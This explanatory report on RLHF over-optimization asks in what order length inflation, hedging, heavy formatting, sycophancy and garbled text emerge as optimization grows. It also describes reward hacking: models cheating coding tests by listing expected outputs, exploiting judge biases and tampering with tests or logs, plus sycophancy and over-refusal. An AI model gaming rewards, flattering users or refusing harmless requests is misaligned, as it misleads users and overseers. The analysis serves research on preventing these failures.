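# The order in which degenerate behaviors appear as RLHF optimization increases

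## Reward models, optimization strength and the behaviors at issue

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Light training raises both the scores and the quality of the answers. But because the reward model only approximates human judgment, under heavier training the scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

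Over-optimized models give longer answers, hedge, overuse headings and bullet points, flatter the user, and in bad cases produce repetition or gibberish. Practitioners often say these behaviors appear in order, starting with the mild faults and ending with gibberish. No published study appears to have tracked when all of them emerge in one controlled experiment, so the order can only be tested using partial evidence about each behavior.

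### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a form of the procedure that later work has largely kept. They showed paid labelers a Reddit post with two candidate summaries and asked which was better. Their reward model was itself a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952:

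P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A one-point gap between two answers' scores predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a two-point gap predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices labelers made. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on the method, stresses in *Lecture 8* that a single score has to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. A point gained through length therefore counts as much as a point gained through correctness.

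The reinforcement learning stage starts from a reference policy, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. They then train a copy of it, called the policy, which defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. At each step the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is a fixed part of the environment. The reward model is instead learned, and it picks up mistakes in training. In most over-optimization experiments it is also frozen, meaning that nobody updates it during the run, so the policy can exploit any mistake it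 starts with until the run ends.

To limit the damage, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions match. At 5 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy. Lambert explains in *Regularization* that estimating the divergence takes little compute. Each model's log-probabilities for the tokens of a sampled answer are added up, and the reference policy's total is subtracted from the policy's. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to the kind of text the reward model was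 trained on.

The weight β, the KL coefficient, sets how tightly the penalty binds. For a given β the objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state as

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

The ideal policy is the reference policy with every answer reweighted by its score. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the ideal policy multiplies the odds in its favor by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Here λ denotes 1/β, the tilt strength. Some papers, including *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), use β for λ itself, so in those papers a larger β means more optimization.

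### Three ways to optimize harder

The simplest way to increase optimization strength is to train for longer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, without a KL penalty, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps about quadrupled the divergence.

Lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, also increases optimization. With a large β, the policy's divergence from the initial model levels off early in the run, and with a small one it keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty behaved much like stopping early: true quality depended on the divergence, whatever the value of β. They warned that this result could be sensitive to other training settings. Where it holds, runs at different values of β go through much the same stages as one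 long run. Evidence on the order of behaviors from sweeps over β can then be compared with evidence from checkpoints along a single run.

The remaining method, best-of-n, changes no weights at all. The reference policy generates n answers and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n means harder selection, and the standard formula for the resulting divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

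The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Past the first few samples, each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, not the exact value earlier papers had assumed. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats for any n. The formula is close when the n samples rarely repeat, as is usual with answers of a paragraph or more. KL divergence thus puts all three methods on one scale, though a nat does not represent the same amount of optimization under each.

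### Gold reward rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen labelers' approval of summaries rise and then fall as β shrank, but human labels were too expensive for a detailed curve. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they treated as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold reward, which is the score from the large model and was not being optimized.

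Gold reward first rose and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constant a governs the early gain, and b governs the losses that later outweigh it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and declines more slowly, reaching zero at 2.7 times its peak distance. This curve cannot be right very near the origin, where its slope is infinite. The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gain peaked after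 more optimization. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same divergence.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and included the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, M, which the earlier work had not managed to fit cleanly. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where K is the permitted KL divergence. Ten times as much preference data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers but trained no policy, so it is still unknown whether the law applies to reinforcement learning. If it does, the divergence at which one laboratory's answers go bad does not predict when they will go bad at another laboratory with more or less preference data.

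Both sets of curves show where quality falls, but not which behavior causes the fall. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that, in other experiments, optimized policies gave very long answers where short ones would have been better, but they report no measure of length, tone or format for the scaling-law runs. One of their examples shows how much a single quality score can hide. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which is correct. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge, while the gold model scored it far lower. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole. The tornado and pothole answers are wrong, but they are not padded, flattering or garbled. The gold model rated the pothole slightly above the sponge, so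 gold reward is also only a stand-in for quality.

### The behaviors

Lambert points out in *Over Optimization* that an over-optimized policy gets better at what the reward model measures, on new prompts as well as old. This distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. The policy's improvement can show up in its answers as the faults described below. The example answers are invented, and all respond to the same prompt: "I think you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. Can you?" A sound reply would be "No, it is far too narrow to see from that distance."

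| Behavior | Meaning | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length inflation | Growth in length that does not improve the answer | "No. The wall is narrow, and narrow things are hard to see from far away, and the Moon is very far away, which makes the wall hard to see." |
| Hedging | Caution or qualification beyond what the real uncertainty calls for | "It may not be visible, though this could depend on many factors, and you may wish to consult an expert." |
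| Heavy formatting | Headings, bold type and lists that the content does not need | "**Overview** • **Answer:** No • **Key factor:** Width • **Takeaway:** Not visible" |
| Sycophancy | Agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment | "What a sharp observation! Yes, you can see it from the Moon." |
| Degenerate text | Output that has broken down as prose | "The wall is visible wall is visible wall is great great great" |

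Some questions need long answers, so length alone is not evidence of degenerate behavior. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, gives a usable test from training on tasks with checkable answers: whether median length climbs steadily while the share of correct answers stays flat. Hedging is harder to identify and shades into refusal. In a set of over-optimized dialogue answers, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) labels some "overly verbose" and others "overly cautious", and the cautious ones include outright refusals. Formatting is suspect when it appears regardless of the prompt, such as a list in response to every question. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes patterns that appear in a large share of answers across different contexts.

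*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has signaled, which makes the behavior easy to score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a broader definition that also includes agreeing with positions that are objectionable rather than false. The narrow definition excludes praise for a mediocre poem, so an experiment that uses it could miss flattery that began before the model started endorsing false beliefs.

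Degenerate text can appear in only part of an answer. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and too many special characters. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a language model as judge, found that the rate of repeated word sequences rose from 11.5 to 13.6 under a standard version of the training. One story from that version reads normally except for a string of stray symbols in the middle of its first sentence, which a repetition count would miss.

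### Onset

To compare when behaviors begin, this report uses "onset" to mean the first point in a run or sweep at which a behavior is measurably more common than in the reference policy. Small increases are easier to detect in some behaviors than in others. Every answer has a length, so a few hundred samples can reveal a modest shift in length. But if 2% of the reference policy's answers are sycophantic, confirming a rise to 3% takes nearly 4,000 answers from each policy. Increased length could therefore look like the first behavior to appear partly because it is the easiest to detect.

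*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of models that learn to cheat on coding tests, uses a higher threshold, placing onset at the first step where at least half of the sampled answers cheat. This threshold can reverse the order of two behaviors, because one that starts early and spreads slowly may reach half of all answers after one that starts late and spreads fast. Onset also varied by chance across repeated runs of the same training recipe, where the median of five runs differed from the median of five others by 24% on average. Coding tests are very different from chat, but if onsets in RLHF are nearly as noisy, a single run cannot establish which of two closely spaced behaviors came first.

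In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in a language-model judge, one bias per run. They defined onset as the point when two signals had both passed their thresholds. The signals were the gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that showed the behavior the bias rewarded. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. In five of the six runs where the policy exploited the bias, the choice of thresholds moved the onset by fewer than 50 steps. In the sixth, where the judge favored a particular format, the onset fell anywhere from step 301 to step 443. If a second behavior had set in at step 400 of that run, the choice of thresholds alone would have determined which came first.

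## Three views of the order

Practitioners describe a sequence that starts with longer and more hedged answers, followed by heavy formatting, then flattery and agreement with the user, and finally repetitive or incoherent text. No review or guide appears to have published this whole sequence as an order in time. Lambert's textbook and lectures list similar behaviors, but not the order in which they appear. A 2026 survey from Fudan University claims a different order.

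### Lists and timelines

In *Lecture 9*, Lambert lists "recurring signatures" of over-optimization in early chat models. In order, they are stock phrases such as "As an AI language model"; uninformative answers, which include repetition and hedging; pandering, which includes self-doubt, excessive apology and sycophancy; and misaligned behavior such as refusing harmless requests. Lambert doesn't say when each behavior appears, and the summary of the same chapter in the Manning edition gives a different order, with over-refusal first, then sycophancy, then repetitiveness. If the *Lecture 9* list were a timeline, it would contradict the reported sequence by putting repetition before sycophancy.

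Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also groups length with formatting, using "chattiness" for longer answers, heavy Markdown, emojis and bulleted lists. His example compares how two versions of Tülu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, answer a question about RLHF. The version trained only on example answers writes four paragraphs of prose. The version further trained on preference comparisons, using a method that controls for length, writes a longer answer with numbered lists and bold headings. A single before-and-after pair cannot show whether the length or the lists came first.

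The Fudan survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes an "escalating hierarchy of mechanisms" with four levels that emerge over time. Policies first exaggerate surface features that raise the score, then fabricate reasoning, then manipulate the judge, and finally tamper with the tests or logs that the score depends on. Verbosity, formatting tricks, politeness and sycophancy all belong to the lowest level, so the hierarchy gives no order among them. It also has no stage of incoherent text. The survey argues that over-optimization in large models rarely looks like total collapse, because the policy learns to look good to the evaluator. It links escalation to more capable models as well as to heavier training, so the levels are not simply stages of one training run.

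The survey's chapter on language models describes verbosity, sycophancy and fabricated reasoning as "complementary strategies" and over-optimization as their combined effect. It covers the four in that order but does not present the order as a timeline. The closest it comes to supporting the reported sequence is a remark that exploiting surface features establishes a "baseline meta-strategy", in which the policy learns that polishing what the evaluator can see earns more reward than doing the task.

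Other lists use different orders. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists, in order, three patterns from ordinary PPO training, which are incoherent text that contains high-scoring words, verbosity, and answers that miss the user's intent. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post, groups problems by cause and leaves the question of which would happen first as an exercise for the reader.

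Some experiments have timed the stages of other behaviors. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked a model as it learned a trick that made the proxy accept failing answers. Signs that the model could assess its own correctness crossed a fixed threshold at about step 27. Signs that it recognized what the proxy rewarded followed at step 47, and signs that it was reasoning about how to exploit the proxy followed at step 103. Sustained cheating began at around step 164. These stages all lead to a single exploit, so their order doesn't show whether padding comes before flattery.

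This record is consistent with three views. On the common-order view, much the same sequence recurs in most runs. On the run-specific view, the reward model, the task and the starting model determine the order in each run. On the separate-defects view, the faults have different causes and appear in the same models without forming a progression. Few authors defend any of these views outright, and Lambert gives arguments for more than one.

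### The common-order view

The case for a common order rests on how easily a policy can reach each behavior. Almost any two answers differ in length, so even a slight preference for longer answers shows up in nearly all of the examples used to train a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model following the principle of preferring longer answers reproduced 57.1% of human choices in the Chatbot Arena dataset and 57.7% in the PRISM dataset, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. The principle applied to more than 96% of the pairs in each dataset.

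Training runs show the expected result. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models' scores correlated strongly with length and that PPO struggled to raise the reward without lengthening the answers. Lambert calls length "Goodhart's favorite axis", after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people try to control it. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to move. Length bias is also hard to remove in advance. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a laboratory's report on its reasoning model, describes varying the lengths in the reward model's training data and adding adversarial examples, but the policy often still learned to lengthen its answers. The laboratory therefore monitored for this throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever it appeared.

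Flattery would come later than padding because it takes more skill. A policy can pad any answer without knowing the user's views, but to agree with users it has to infer what they believe, and many prompts reveal no belief.

Broken text would come last because the reference policy almost never produces it. Suppose a padded answer is a fifth as probable as a plain one under the reference policy and scores 2 points higher. By the formula for the ideal policy, the padded answer is favored once the tilt strength λ passes 0.8. A garbled answer with the same 2-point advantage, but only a trillionth of the plain answer's probability, needs a λ of nearly 14. The KL penalty therefore still suppresses gibberish at tilt strengths where it no longer suppresses padding. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* presents the same idea as an intuition, that the penalty keeps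 sentences natural but does little to stop long, fluent paragraphs that exploit the reward. Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work is also consistent with this view, since one of their garbled summaries came from a policy 260 nats away from its reference.

If this view is right, a developer can predict the sequence for a new reward model without examining it. Responses should get longer early on, and gibberish should appear last. The amount of optimization needed to reach each stage may vary between reward models, but the order should stay the same, so rising length would be an early warning of the other degenerate behaviors.

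### The run-specific view

The calculation above gives the padded and garbled answers the same 2-point advantage. If the reward model mistakenly gave the garbled answer a 40-point advantage, the ideal policy would favor it at a λ of 0.7, before favoring the padded one. On the run-specific view, such errors decide the order, and they differ between reward models.

Whether answers get longer or shorter depends on the reward. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the reward favored short answers. Within 100 steps, the policy's answers became 73% shorter and stopped including reasoning, and its validation accuracy fell by 17 points. The researchers then tried four strengths of correction for this bias. From weakest to strongest, they changed answer length by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%.

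Wang and colleagues provide the best timings. They planted biases in a judge, which added the same bonus whenever an answer showed the planted feature, and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of task. The table gives the step at which exploitation began.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
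| A set format | 301 | Never |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The policy found and exploited the format bonus in only one task, and blessings only in the other. Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often each feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. Within each task, exploitation began earlier for features more closely associated with success. The starting model's abilities also mattered. When asked, it produced the set format in 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format also spread more slowly once exploitation had begun.

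Some of these results don't support the run-specific view. Part of the order carried over between tasks, since self-praise came last in both and particular words came well before it. The table also combines separate runs, and a policy that could exploit all four biases in a single run might start exploiting them in a different order.

Other training choices also change the timing. In their study of cheating on coding tests, Deng and colleagues found that models that cheated more at the start did not always reach widespread cheating sooner. Choosing a different curriculum from the same pool of problems let training run 96.6% longer before cheating became widespread. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested an objective that rewards varied output. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimized severely, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached about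 the same KL divergence from their references without immediately collapsing. A given KL divergence therefore does not correspond to a fixed stage, even within one family of models.

Some flaws are specific to one reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. Repairs can also change the order. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a policy against a small judge model and got overlong replies, needless questions and word-for-word repetition of earlier turns. Adding filters and a length-based reward stopped some of the simpler exploits but introduced new ones. A much stronger judge was harder to exploit in any of these ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features that a correction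 for length is most likely to disturb.

On this view, a developer has to test a new reward model before predicting the order. The developer could use it to score pairs of answers that differ only in length, formatting or agreement, then check how often the starting policy already shows each feature. A reward model that undervalues length should make answers shorter from the start. Repeated runs with the same setup should show the same order, apart from chance variation.

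### The separate-defects view

On the common-order and run-specific views, the behaviors all come from one process, in which training optimizes a policy for a flawed score. On the separate-defects view, they have different causes, some of which act before reinforcement learning begins.

Over-refusal is a well-known example. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), and critics blamed too much RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls it inaccurate to blame the training method. He argues that the developers' data-collection guidelines set the balance between caution and helpfulness, and that deployment settings such as the system prompt contributed. He traces sycophancy to preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive or confident. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that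 validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. In his lecture, Lambert attributes the fault to a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the primary rewards. That explanation depends on the source of the signal and does not require the model to have passed through stages of padding and formatting.

Repetition can appear before reinforcement learning begins. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes two models trained on mathematics problems, one rewarded for correct answers and the other for a combination of format and length. Both repeated themselves heavily at the start, mostly by stacking copies of the command that marks a final answer, but the repetition cleared up within 15 training steps.

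A broken optimizer can also cause collapse without any contribution from the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives four possible causes for a sudden jump in KL divergence: an excessive learning rate, an exploit in the reward model, a policy that has narrowed to one template, and a single bad batch of data. Each has its own remedy. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise covers collapse and reward-driven failures in separate chapters, though it deals with training that uses programmed checks instead of learned reward models.

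The separate-defects view predicts which faults will appear with a new reward model based on their sources, such as sycophancy from ratings that reward agreement, but it doesn't predict their order. Replacing the reward model should remove the faults that came from it and leave the others in place. Repairing one fault should not make another appear sooner. The run-specific view disagrees on this last point, because it holds that exploits compete and that blocking one sends the policy toward the next. The dialogue experiment supports the run-specific view here, at least for faults that a judge rewards. It doesn't provide evidence about faults that come from a learning rate or from the reference policy.

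### Where the views part

| Question | Common order | Run-specific order | Separate defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does length lead? | Yes, in most runs | Only if the reward model overvalues length enough | Sometimes, by coincidence |
| Where does sycophancy fall? | After length and formatting | Anywhere, depending on how strongly the reward model favors agreement | Wherever the data reward it, with no fixed relation to the other faults |
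| Is incoherent text last? | Yes | Not if the reward model scores it highly enough | Not necessarily, since it can be present before training |
| Does the order transfer? | Yes | Only to runs with similar ingredients | There is no order to transfer |

The views make the same prediction about length when the reward model strongly favors long answers, so another run with such a model cannot distinguish between them. A useful test would need a reward model with little or no length bias. If answers still grew longer before anything else changed, that would support the common-order view.

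Sycophancy may not have a fixed place in the order, because its rate doesn't have to rise steadily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows mathematically that the effect of optimization can change sign as λ grows, when a few rare answers with extremely high rewards come to dominate. A behavior could appear early and fade later, and a researcher who examined only the final model would miss it.

Length inflation and incoherent text can overlap, which makes them hard to order. *Chart-RVR* (2025) rewarded a model directly for longer reasoning about charts, and the model sometimes filled the extra space with line breaks and other meaningless characters. This kind of exploit usually appeared early in training and could make the policy collapse suddenly and never recover. The filler counts as both behaviors, so they appeared together. However, the reward was a programmed rule, and a learned reward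 model might have given the filler a lower score.

It is hardest to settle whether the order transfers, because experiments at different laboratories usually differ in reward model, task and starting model all at once. An experiment could hold the task and starting model fixed, train against several reward models, and repeat each run enough times to measure chance variation. If the common-order view is right, the sequence will be the same in every run. If the run-specific view is right, the sequence will differ between reward models but match across repeats with the same one. If the separate-defects view is right, changing the reward model will shift when some behaviors start but not others.

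## Why a policy would take up some behaviors before others

Optimization makes a behavior more common when answers that show it score higher than other answers to the same prompt. How soon this happens depends mainly on two quantities that a developer can estimate before training: the share of the reference policy's answers that already show the behavior, and the number of points the reward model adds for it. The view that behaviors appear in a common order across runs rests mostly on the shares, while the view that the order is specific to each run rests mostly on the points.

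### The covariance rule

Let f equal 1 for an answer that shows the behavior and 0 for one that doesn't. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(λr) and then rescales, so the share of its answers that show the behavior is

E_λ[f] = E_ref[ f · e^(λr) ] / E_ref[ e^(λr) ]

Here E_ref is an average over the reference policy's answers to one prompt. When λ is small, e^(λr) is close to 1 + λr. Substituting this and dropping terms in λ² gives

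E_λ[f] ≈ E_ref[f] + λ · ( E_ref[f·r] − E_ref[f] · E_ref[r] )

The expression in parentheses is the covariance of the behavior with the reward, so the early change in any behavior is λ times that covariance. The same holds if f is a count, such as the number of words.

For a yes/no behavior the covariance has a simple form. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's answers show the behavior, and these answers score g points more on average than the rest. Then

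covariance = p · (1 − p) · g

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the answers show the behavior, and close to zero when almost none or almost all of them do. Optimization has little variation to select on when the answers hardly differ.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves the small-λ rule as its Theorem 2. Theorem 1 gives the exact change at every λ, which is the covariance of f with e^(λr) divided by the average of e^(λr). Both theorems apply to any measurable behavior, although the paper's experiments concern sycophancy.

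The covariance is computed over answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives high scores to all answers about cooking, and those answers tend to contain lists, training doesn't push the policy to write more lists. It does so only if answers with lists outscore answers without them on the same question. A behavior can also spread without raising the score itself. If answers with headings are usually longer, training with a reward model that scores headings highly will also make answers longer.

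The small-λ rule describes only the start of optimization. The paper also shows that the rate of change at any λ is the covariance measured on the policy's answers at that λ, which may differ from the covariance at the start. Suppose 5% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, and all the other answers get the same score. Of the flattering answers, 99% score half a point below the others and 1% score 5 points above them. Flattering answers score lower on average, so they become rarer at first, falling to 4.4% at λ = 0.42. But as λ grows, the exponential gives more and more weight to the few that score high. Flattery is back at 5% by λ = 0.68 and reaches 9.9% at λ = 1, though an experimenter who stopped at 0.42 would conclude that this reward model discourages it.

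### A worked example

Suppose that four behaviors occur independently of one another and that each adds a fixed number of points to an answer's score. The odds of each behavior are then multiplied by e^(λg), and a behavior reaches half of all answers when

λ = ln( (1 − p)/p ) / g

The shares and points below are invented.

| Behavior | Points | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 | Reaches half at λ = |
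|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 1 | 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% | 96% | 0.85 |
| Lists | 0.8 | 20% | 36% | 55% | 73% | 86% | 1.73 |
| Flattery | 1 | 5% | 13% | 28% | 51% | 74% | 2.94 |
| Broken text | 4 | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 0.3% | 14% | 90% | 3.45 |

These numbers match the order that practitioners report. Broken text comes last even though it scores highest, because it starts at one answer in a million. It then rises suddenly, from 3 answers per 1,000 at λ = 2 to more common than flattery at λ = 4. Raising broken text to half of all answers takes 6.2 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.09 nats for long answers.

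A different reward model can change the order even if the reference policy stays the same. If the reward model gives flattery 3 points and length only 0.3, flattery comes first at λ = 0.98, followed by lists at 1.73, length at 2.82, and broken text, still last, at 3.45. The order is more sensitive to points than to rarity because the formula divides by the points but takes only the logarithm of the odds. In the original example, halving the points for flattery would double the λ required, from 2.94 to 5.89, while halving its starting share would raise it only to 3.66.

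As with the garbled answer discussed earlier, a large enough scoring error could make broken text the first behavior to reach half of all answers. With an error of 20 points, this would happen at λ = 0.69. The order is different if onset means becoming one percentage point more common. Long answers reach that threshold by λ = 0.05 and flattery by λ = 0.19, but broken text doesn't reach it until λ = 0.46.

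Theorem 3 of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that how much best-of-n changes behavior depends on how answers rank by reward, not on how many points separate them. If broken text always outscores everything else, best-of-n returns it whenever at least one of the n samples is broken. For a one-in-a-million behavior, this happens half the time when n is about 693,000, whether the advantage is 4 points or 20. Once broken text ranks at the top, a larger scoring error in its favor would make it appear earlier under the ideal policy but not under best-of-n.

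### What training can reach

The ideal policy reweights every possible answer, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy produces during training. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team that planted biases in a language-model judge) drew 512 answers per training step, 8 for each of 64 prompts. At that rate, a one-in-a-million behavior would turn up about once every 1,950 steps, and their runs lasted only 200 or 400. A 20-point bonus for a behavior has no effect on a run that never samples that behavior. Broken text could still become more common for other reasons, such as an unstable optimizer, and the reward model could then reinforce it.

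Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for how sampling slows rare behaviors. The laboratory trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, in units of the group's standard deviation. Each sampled answer makes answers like it more or less probable, in proportion to this relative score. A behavior shown by a share π of the samples therefore gets a push proportional to π. If its answers outscore the rest by g standard deviations, their average relative score is (1 − π)g, so the push is proportional to π(1 − π)g. The other answers get an equal push in the opposite direction. The logarithm of the behavior's odds, L, therefore grows at the rate

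dL/dt ≈ 2c · g · π(1 − π)

where c is a constant of the training setup. Under the ideal policy, by contrast, L grows at the same rate g per unit of λ however rare the behavior is. The additional factor π(1 − π) has a large effect. Solving the equation gives a time to reach half of all answers proportional to

( 1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p) ) / g

For a rare behavior, the 1/p term dominates, so a behavior that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. The table applies this to the original example, treating the points as standard deviations and setting the figure for long answers to 1.

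| Behavior | λ needed under the ideal policy | Training time needed under the sampling equation |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 1 | 1 |
| Lists | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Flattery | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Broken text | 4.1 | About 69,000 |

Sampling thus favors common behaviors, and it can undo much of the effect of a biased reward model. If flattery earns 3 points, the ideal policy adopts it well before lists, but under the sampling equation the two appear at almost the same time, with lists slightly earlier. GRPO also limits how much a scoring error can help a rare answer. In a group of eight, a single outlier can be at most about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, however much the reward model overrates it.

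This equation omits the KL penalty and assumes that the advantage g stays constant. Reflection AI tested a companion equation for the reward itself. With one constant fitted to a single run, its predicted gains in each reward component had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. A simpler forecast, based on the best score the model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. Reflection AI also used measurements from before training to predict whether a given fault would grow or shrink under different reward functions, then adjusted the rewards to reduce template-heavy answers and unnecessary Markdown. It reports that these predictions got the direction right, which is a weaker test than predicting which of several faults would appear first.

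The laboratory also ran into the sampling problem with a behavior it wanted. Its starting model rarely admitted that it didn't know an answer, so reinforcement learning had too few such admissions to reward. The team first fine-tuned the model on a set of examples, about two-thirds of which were such admissions, and this gave reinforcement learning something to amplify.

Sampling more answers per prompt should make rare behaviors appear earlier, and Deng and colleagues found signs of this in their coding runs. Increasing the number from 16 to 32 or 64 could make widespread cheating start earlier. A cheat that appears in 1% of answers has a 15% chance of turning up at least once in 16 answers and a 47% chance in 64. Two laboratories with the same reward model and starting policy could therefore see the same behavior start at different times if one samples more answers per prompt.

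Yet starting frequency and reward don't fully explain which behaviors a policy takes up first. In one of the team's environments, a program earned full reward if it passed the example tests printed in the prompt. Many incorrect programs were real attempts at the problem that happened to pass those tests. Programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer at first but eventually dominated, even though both kinds earned the same reward. A likely explanation is transfer between prompts, since listing expected outputs works on any problem, whereas a lucky bug works on only one. Deng and colleagues included this kind of transfer in a simulator they built to predict onset. They fitted it to 10 runs of a small model and used it to predict the median onset for a larger one under eight training recipes. Its average error was 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate based on five real runs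 of each recipe. Padding may spread the same way, since it also works on any prompt. All of this evidence comes from rewards based on tests, however, and the pattern may be different with learned reward models.

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) reports another case where starting shares and average rewards were not enough to predict the outcome. The team trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems whose solutions came in distinct formats, then rewarded correct answers. Unlike the behaviors in the worked example, the formats exclude one another, so one can grow only at the expense of the others. In one run, a model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another. Within a single pass through the training problems, the less common format had taken over. When the team doubled the amount of the more common format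 in the pretraining data, the new model started with similar shares, and the less common format was still more accurate, but the more common format took over and overall accuracy fell. Model size also mattered. With the same pretraining data, a model with a billion parameters converged on solutions in plain language, while the smaller one converged on code.

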